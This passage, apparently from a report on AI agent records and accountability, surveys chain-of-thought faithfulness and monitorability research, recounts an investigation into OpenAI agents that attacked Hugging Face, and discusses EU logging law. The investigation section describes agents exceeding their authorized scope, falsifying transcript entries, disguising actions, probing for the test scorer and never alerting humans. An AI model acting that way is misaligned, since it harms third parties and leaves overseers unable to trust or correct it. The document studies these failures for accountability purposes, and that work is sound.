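Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so the retailer's trace may include a stated reason for the notice. This can seem like a more direct answer than any replay, but it may leave out other influences. Suppose the notice agent wrote: "The policy agent found a breach. 12.5% of deliveries were late and the limit is 10%, so I will send the notice." The agent gives the policy as the reason for ending the contract, but doesn't mention the email asking for fewer suppliers, which the expert's replays showed could also produce a notice.

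Researchers call a model's recorded reasoning a chain of thought, or CoT, and many treat it as an explanation of what the model did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which disputes that assumption, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

### What an accurate account requires

Recorded reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the output. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide this into three requirements. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, which for an AI agent could be an action:

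- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so somebody who has read the reasoning should have little doubt about what the model did next.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so once we know the reasoning, the prompt should tell us almost nothing more about the action.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the reasoning changes the action.

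The notice agent's recorded reasoning is sufficient, since anyone who read it would expect a notice. It is incomplete if the email makes a notice more likely even when the reasoning stays the same, and unnecessary if the agent would have sent the notice whatever it had written.

Jia and colleagues point out that a transcript can't establish that the recorded reasoning was necessary for the action, because testing this requires changing the reasoning and observing the effect. Completeness is also hard to judge from one transcript, since it concerns probabilities and a transcript records only one outcome. A lawyer who only reads the transcript can therefore judge little beyond sufficiency, and a made-up excuse can be sufficient too.

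### Explanations requested afterward

Text that a model writes before it acts becomes part of the context for the action, so it can influence the action, though it doesn't always. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes reasoning as post hoc if the model produces it when the conclusion is already certain, even if the conclusion appears after it in the text.

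An explanation requested after the action cannot have influenced it. If the retailer asks the notice agent a week later why it ended the contract, the model writes a new explanation based on whatever is then in its context. If the email is no longer there, the model cannot cite it. Even with the full transcript, the model may simply pick the most plausible reason, as a human reader might.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that they didn't match the model's own explanation. One part of the model estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lin and colleagues asked models which sentences an answer was based on, and the models were often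 wrong as well.

The retailer should therefore store a later explanation as a separate entity, with its own time and model version, so that readers don't mistake it for the reasoning that preceded the notice.

### Planting a hint

To test whether reasoning is complete, researchers need cases where they know what influenced the model. Turpin and colleagues created such cases in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay that criticizes how people interpret this research, they compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature affected the model's answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it.

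Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a more recent version of the experiment:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher counts it as influenced.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning in these cases and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

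Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39% of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose files are available to download, on 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to the size of the model. It also varied with the type of hint:

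| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. A manager's email asking for fewer suppliers is arguably closer to social pressure, though exam questions are a poor guide to how models behave in a supplier review.

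These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. Young's second method, which counted certain keywords as acknowledgment, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. A model can mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion affected its answer. The result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests the figures differ because the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as acknowledgment, and the model may have changed.

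Step 3 also has a problem. Young ran each question without a hint only once per model, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some answers may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, and in those cases the reasoning correctly omitted it.

### What an omission shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that when reasoning omits a hint, it may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that affected a model's output, but what it includes may still be accurate.

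They first sampled many answers to the same question. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k samples drawn from those n mentions it is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a small Gemma model and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 samples. When the hint was in the metadata, the chance barely rose with more samples for the three small models they tested.

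This measure overstates what a reader can expect from a single trace. Suppose two of 20 replays of the notice agent mention the email. If ten of the 20 are drawn at random, the chance that at least one mentions it is 76%. The chance for any one replay is 10%, and the retailer's trace contains only one original run.

Their second test provides better evidence. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. An expert could do the same with the notice agent by combining each version of the context with each version of the reasoning. Suppose the summary mentions the port strike, and the probabilities are as follows:

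| Email in the context | Reasoning the model is given | Probability of a notice |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the email | 0.05 |
| Yes | Written without the email | 0.15 |
| No | Written with the email | 0.45 |
| Yes | Written with the email | 0.60 |

The direct effect is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Most of the email's influence therefore passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the email. For instance, the email might have led the model to describe the supplier as "a marginal account", which a reader would take as an assessment of the supplier.

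Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor hint in all three small models, on every task. Their automatic judge was poor at recognizing mentions of a hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. But they repeated two other tests using only cases with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions. The evidence supports their claim that reasoning can affect an answer without mentioning the hint. This doesn't help the supplier's lawyer much, because the recorded reasoning still doesn't mention the email.

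### Editing and truncating the reasoning

Other experiments change a model's written reasoning to test whether its answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues cut off chains of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also replaced a sentence with a mistaken one and had the model continue from there. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could more often reach the answer without it.

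Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the role of difficulty more closely. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue:

| Questions | Accuracy without an inserted error | Errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
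| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the mathematics questions received numerical errors and the others received verbal ones. But when Jia and Mu inserted numerical errors into harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of them led to a wrong answer, about 16 times the rate for GSM8K.

When the model recovered, it is less clear whether it ignored the text or noticed the error and corrected it. The judge's estimate of how often the model ignored the error ranged from 4% to 89% of those cases, depending on the instructions. A low rate of wrong answers therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was unnecessary.

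For the policy agent, comparing 12.5% with a limit of 10% is easy, so its written reasoning may have made no difference. The notice agent's choice may be harder if it has to weigh the strike against the email. An expert could change "found a breach" to "found no breach" in the notice agent's reasoning and replay the agent from that point several times. If it still sent the notice in most replays, the decision probably didn't depend on that sentence.

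It is hard to tell from reading a model's reasoning which steps affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models continue 50 times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the probability that the model would reach its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One of these steps had no effect, while the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models given only the text found important steps better than a simple baseline did, but they missed much of what the measurements showed.

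Du and colleagues also found that harder problems had more solutions with at least one important step. However, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning became more common as tasks got harder, and that 185 of 790 correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning. These results can both be true, because written reasoning can influence a model's answer while giving a misleading account of how the model reached it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) likewise finds that influence and faithfulness do not always occur together.

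### Comparing the text with the computation

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text, can look for signs that it has made a decision before it writes anything. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports evidence that models trained to follow instructions often choose their answer before they begin to reason. If the notice agent had already decided to send the notice, its reference to the policy might be a justification added afterward. Jia and Mu's experiments suggest that this is less likely on hard tasks, where an inserted error often changes the answer.

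*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system for finding where a model's written reasoning diverges from its computation. For each token of the reasoning, VERITAS translates activity in the model's successive layers into words. A classifier then uses features of these translations to detect unfaithful reasoning. The classifier's output is a prediction, and the translations are interpretations that also need checking.

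Anthropic's method of tracing calculations gives more detail, but Jia and Mu note that it takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples. Customers who use a model through a provider's service can't normally see the model's activations, so the retailer would need the provider's help to use any of these methods.

### What reasoning can reveal

Recorded reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't completely explain an action. If the notice agent had written, "The email asks for fewer suppliers, so I will send the notice," the lawyer would have had a strong reason to investigate the email. A program that checked the reasoning before the agent acted could have held the notice for a person to review.

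Researchers use the term "monitorability" for whether someone can detect harmful behavior by reading an agent's recorded reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes it from faithfulness. If a harmful action is too difficult to carry out without written reasoning, some of the reasoning behind it has to appear in the text, but a reader must also be able to understand that text to detect the harm. A simple action, such as sending a notice, may not require any written reasoning.

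Measurements suggest that recorded reasoning contains evidence that a record of actions and answers would miss. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies small models that pass data through the same layers several times. Monitors that could not see the reasoning did much worse than those that could. In several examples, the reasoning stated a connection to a planted cue that the final answer left out.

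*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also concludes that reading the reasoning can reveal more than an action log alone, but warns against treating it as ground truth. If the recorded reasoning for a suspicious action contains nothing incriminating, the record may be incomplete or misleading. The absence of the email from the notice agent's reasoning therefore doesn't clear the retailer. A mention would be stronger evidence, but the expert would still need replays to find out whether the email affected the outcome.

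A retailer can't assume that a detailed explanation is reliable, because the evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites earlier research that found longer chains of thought generally easier to monitor. But Young found no consistent relationship between a model's typical reasoning length and its faithfulness, and in Anthropic's study the unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported in September that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

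### What a customer can keep

Engineering Reliable Coding Agents notes that customers of hosted models only sometimes receive visible reasoning. A provider may return the raw text, a summary, or only the answer and any tool calls. If the retailer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can keep everything the model writes.

An expert who has the raw text can compare the reasoning with the action and, if the software allows it, edit a sentence and let the model continue. A summary is less useful because the model never acted on it. It can also omit something important, as the summarizing agent omitted the port strike. If the notice agent's raw reasoning mentioned the email and the provider's summary didn't, the lawyer would wrongly conclude that the agent had never considered it.

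If the retailer keeps only the final answers, it may lose even more information. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The instructions may account for part of this gap, because they told the models to select one answer, and a model could do that without explaining its choice. The retailer's notices have the same limitation if the template asks only for a decision and a policy reference.

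The retailer should record which form of reasoning it received and who produced it. In PROV, a provider's summary would be an entity derived from the raw reasoning and attributed to the provider. If the provider includes hidden reasoning in its token counts, the trace may show that the model generated much more text than the retailer received. The lawyer would then know that there was more to ask for, but not what it contained.

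Even when a provider returns the raw text, the retailer will have no copy if it leaves OpenTelemetry's content recording off or if its software saves only the final message. The lawyer would then have to ask the provider, which may already have deleted the text.

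## The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers received the raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs of OpenAI agents and used it to investigate why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The supplier's lawyer, by contrast, may never see the raw reasoning of the agent that sent the notice.

The attack grew out of a test of hacking skills that OpenAI ran on its models in early July. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and between July 11 and 13 about 700 of them took part in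 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) describe how they reconstructed these events in six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

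### Two records of the same events

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board and the agents' transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split to fit the board's length limit. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

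As with the retailer's shared store of notes, no record linked a message on the board to the run that wrote it or the runs that read it. The investigators had to find the writing action in one transcript and the reading actions in others. In PROV terms, they were working out which activity generated each message and which activities used it.

This tracing showed that the agent that started the main board passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from the second agent, directly or through other agents.

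Tracing also corrected the investigators' belief that a recurring word on the board was the name of a project phase. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the agent handing out assignments. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident, so confirming who wrote a message required finding it in a transcript.

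Even the correct order of messages did not establish that one agent had taken an idea from another. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another agent did the same. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, although the order suggests copying, because its reasoning described the mailbox as a new convention, needed now that the main list had grown too long. The transcript does support copying by a later agent, which looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention.

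### How sampling exposed missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell how much of the agents' activity they covered. On the second visit, they tested this:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files.
2. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written and read each message.
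3. They used the surrounding text to judge which messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the search found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely and found six. With so few messages, three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for writers that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

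The investigators had already written in their draft that important events might be missing when OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set. This time OpenAI had selected every run from the relevant week that mentioned the board's location, whether or not the run showed signs of an attack.

| Transcripts | Messages tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
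| About 285, first search | 15 about the attack | 3 traced |
| About 285, closer search | The same 15 | 6 traced |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 about the attack | 25% traced |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 traced to the exact action, and 6 more to an agent |

The last row covers messages on every subject, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others, but this difference can't explain such a large improvement.

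In some of the six partial matches, the transcript ended before the agent had sent the message. In others, the agent's environment had reset to an earlier state, which erased recent steps from the transcript and from the agent's own context but left the messages on the board. One agent later came across messages it had written and noted that it did not remember sending them.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Their sample of 100 messages is slightly less conclusive on its own. One message was untraced, so agents outside the set could have written about 5% of all messages. Another 93 had exact matches, so the transcripts could contain between 86% and 97% of the activity. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the activity lost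 to resets at 3% to 4%.

The test was possible only because the board and the transcripts were separate records. The test could not detect agents that read the board without writing to it, or messages sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that passed through the software store. The investigators found nothing to contradict the estimate, but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

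The supplier's lawyer could use the same method. Suppose the lawyer picks 60 notes at random from the retailer's shared store and asks for the trace of the run that wrote each one. If the retailer can produce only 45, the lawyer can estimate that about a quarter of the notes in the store come from runs whose traces the retailer has not disclosed or no longer has, with a margin of error from roughly 15% to 38%. The lawyer could then ask for more traces without guessing what was in them.

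A complete record can also contain false entries, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, though they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. It may be referring to different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before they published theirs. Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had already gained administrator access to the system that ran it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and found no sign that any succeeded, but they could not rule it out.

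### Working out the time of each action

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times within the limits on time and computing power. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would place step 120 at 14:10.

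To check the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the accuracy for a typical action, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had other known times close to it. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

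Errors of a few minutes in the estimated times make little difference to the order of events over several days. They matter more when two agents announce the same discovery at almost the same time and the question is whether one learned it from the other. A message that one agent wrote and the other read is then better evidence than the estimated times.

### AI analysts

The three investigators had six days and more than a thousand transcripts of this length, too many to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

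The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to alert a human. For each part of a transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports totaling well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but they had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

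They did catch several errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analyst's report did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it answered that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. A person who read only these reports could have thought the agent's actions were much less serious than they were.

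Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They believe a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no human team could have covered the material in the time available.

Counts based on these searches are therefore uncertain. For example, the search for falsified entries missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified some. Findings based on particular messages are more certain, because a person can read those messages and the transcript around them.

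### What the records established

The sequence of the main events is well supported. The investigators' times for the turning points closely match those in OpenAI's timeline (all in UTC):

| Event | Investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares exposed Hugging Face credentials on the board | July 10, about 09:40 | July 10, 09:41 |
| An agent first obtains internal data from a Hugging Face server | July 11, about 04:40 | July 11, 04:38 |
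| An agent first runs its own commands there | July 11, about 16:00 | July 11, 16:07 |

The two accounts are not fully independent. The investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details, and their work informed OpenAI's report. The accounts also differ in places. The investigators write that the agent found two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI counts 14.

The records also show that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents' roles are clear too. The agents that became the attack's main coordinators on July 11 included the first one to run commands on Hugging Face's systems. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments on July 9 and 10 was not a main coordinator.

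The motive is less certain. An AI analyst tagged the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, and these were among the most common:

| Apparent reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that scored the test, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
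| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. They conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions.

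An action log could not settle this disagreement, because an agent would download a dataset of earlier attempts in the same way whether it was looking for solutions or for clues about the scorer. The investigators' reading has more support, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and so had little reason to look for a solution. But the two motives overlap, and the investigators acknowledge that they were often hard to tell apart.

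### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message on the board, the agents had a way to produce answers that the scorer would accept. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

This false belief explains why the agents, which had the right answers, did not submit them and went on to attack another company. Their reasoning and messages show that they were looking for a way around the imagined check and hoped Hugging Face's systems held information about it. A reader who had only a log of their actions might suspect theft or sabotage.

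It also explains why some agents agreed to experiments that could end their runs. An agent that had already seen the correct answer believed the scorer would disqualify it, so it had little to lose. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, hesitated before agreeing and then wrote that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero".

The investigators could also trace the belief through the record. The first agent told its successor at handover that the board had the answer but could not use it because the scorer was strict. The successor then organized much of the later work around that problem. PROV is meant to describe this kind of derivation, although what passed between the agents was a mistaken belief about the test.

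The investigators could not tell from the transcripts that the belief was false, because none of the agents knew it was. They needed OpenAI to tell them how it had configured the scorer.

How much the belief influenced the agents is still a matter of judgment. Recorded reasoning can leave out other influences, as the experiments with planted hints showed. The evidence here is stronger than a single explanation would be, because many agents wrote about the check before they acted, sent one another messages about it and did work that would have been pointless without it. Telling the agents the truth and running them again would test the belief's influence directly. The investigators could not do this with the main model, or ask it anything, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

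The reasoning also contains evidence that agents recognized they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Such doubts rarely stopped the agents. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

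### What stayed unknown

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that an AI analyst had classified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The agents had started at different times, and none of them had written about a shared deadline, so the investigators think that some outside process ended the runs. They don't know which process did this or why, or whether the agents would eventually have found a way to pass the test.

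The investigators also could not determine where some agents got the idea that Hugging Face might host parts of the test, or whether they had any good reason for it. Agents tried to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, as though the scorer would never read it. The investigators suggest that this may come from training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, but they could not confirm it.

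The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way, so the main evidence comes from OpenAI. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Since the agents did not choose their tasks, this is good evidence that impossible or very hard tasks led them to use the board.

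OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly tried to probe systems outside the task during one training run behind the main model, and that agents had sometimes received rewards for such behavior. This may explain why the agents were disposed to look for a way around the test, but not why they chose Hugging Face. The messages and reasoning from July are better evidence of why they made that choice.

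### The alert of June 27

OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the evaluation two weeks before the attack. On June 26, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the software store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the activity to that run and found that its agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

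The report gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have thought scanning was normal for a hacking test, believed the agents could not get out, or wanted to avoid losing the results. Each explanation would fit the published facts, and nothing in the report favors one over the others.

The agents continued, and on July 4 their activity made the store unavailable. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered the administrator-level access. They took the store offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed on July 7. Within about a day, agents had set up a new message board.

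According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time of these repairs, or did not see its significance. But responders had identified the board on June 27, and another internal team had observed similar activity in late May. OpenAI has not published the messages or notes that would show where this information or its significance was lost, as the retailer's records do for the port strike.

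Investigators could read the reasoning immediately before a single agent's decision to join the attack, but the public has only one sentence about the decision to let the evaluation continue. The records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for reviewable decisions, such as who approved a step and on what information, would be more useful here than any further detail about the agents.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such an alert might have helped, although the run continued after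 people received the June 27 alert.

### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the role of the test itself. How well the safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation were out of scope.

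OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until July 19. Even within those dates, the investigators saw only one transcript and no board messages from before July 6.

One could object that these terms gave the company under investigation too much control. It decided which questions outsiders could ask, supplied all the data and provided the model that read most of it. It could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. Readers can't check those paraphrases against the original.

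Wijk and colleagues answer part of this objection. OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report marks. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They also admit to a conflict of interest, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

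When the investigators' sample of the transcripts showed that most of the attack was missing, OpenAI confirmed the problem with a larger sample and provided the data to correct it. This is some evidence that OpenAI cooperated on the questions both sides had agreed to. The investigators had no comparable way to test OpenAI's account of June 27.

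## What European law asks of logs and of explanations

The outside investigators at OpenAI saw only what the company had agreed to show them. In the European Union, two laws give people affected by an automated decision legal rights that don't depend on a company's agreement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, includes a right to information about such decisions. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation and will require some companies to keep logs of their AI systems. A company can keep all the logs the Act requires and still fail to give a lawful explanation.

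### From supplier to loan applicant

The supplier's lawyer can't use any of these rules if the supplier is a company. The GDPR protects only people, and the AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related products or systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring but not reviewing a company's deliveries.

If the supplier were a sole trader, the delivery figures would be personal data and the GDPR would apply. The logging duties probably would not apply, although Annex III includes decisions to end work-related contracts, which might include a self-employed courier's contract.

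Both laws protect loan applicants. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Suppose the retailer also offers personal loans and uses the same five agents to decide on them. An applicant has made 112 payments on earlier loans, 14 of them late. Nine of the late payments were made during a bank strike, and the lending policy excuses those. As before, the summary leaves out the strike. The notice agent, whose context includes an emailed request for fewer small loans, sends the applicant a refusal.

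### Who must log what, and for how long

Article 12 of the AI Act is a rule about design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations that may lead to a risk, or to a substantial modification of the system
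- monitoring by the provider, the company that developed the system, after its release
- monitoring by the deployer, the organization that uses it

A retailer that built the pipeline for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. No such list exists for loans, so the retailer must decide for itself whether to record prompts, model versions or the links between agents. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests that a log of each model call would serve all three purposes. It also recommends identifiers for datasets and runs, so that an engineer can trace how a model was made.

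Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and similar institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. If the applicant first complained after eight months, the retailer might have lawfully deleted the logs.

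Because the duty covers only logs "under their control", the retailer has no duty to keep logs it never had when another company hosts the notice agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the provider of an agent and the provider of its model may be different legal entities with different obligations. Article 25(4) of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaches can now lead to fines under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

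The Omnibus also postponed all of these logging duties. For Annex III systems, they now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For safety-related products, they apply from August 2, 2028. A private company's system already in use by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The retailer and a regulator could disagree about whether a new version of the scoring model is a significant change.

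### One system or five

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats agents that coordinate linked actions as a single system if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would make it difficult for the retailer to argue that only the scoring agent assesses creditworthiness and that the summarizing agent just shortens text. The loss of the bank strike would then happen inside the regulated system.

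The boundary would still leave out some useful records. If a separate pipeline for sorting mail had saved the email to the shared notes, that pipeline would probably not count as part of the lending system, so the Act would not require a log of the run that saved it.

The host of the notice agent may have duties of its own. Under the draft, an AI system is high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A sentence excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes them.

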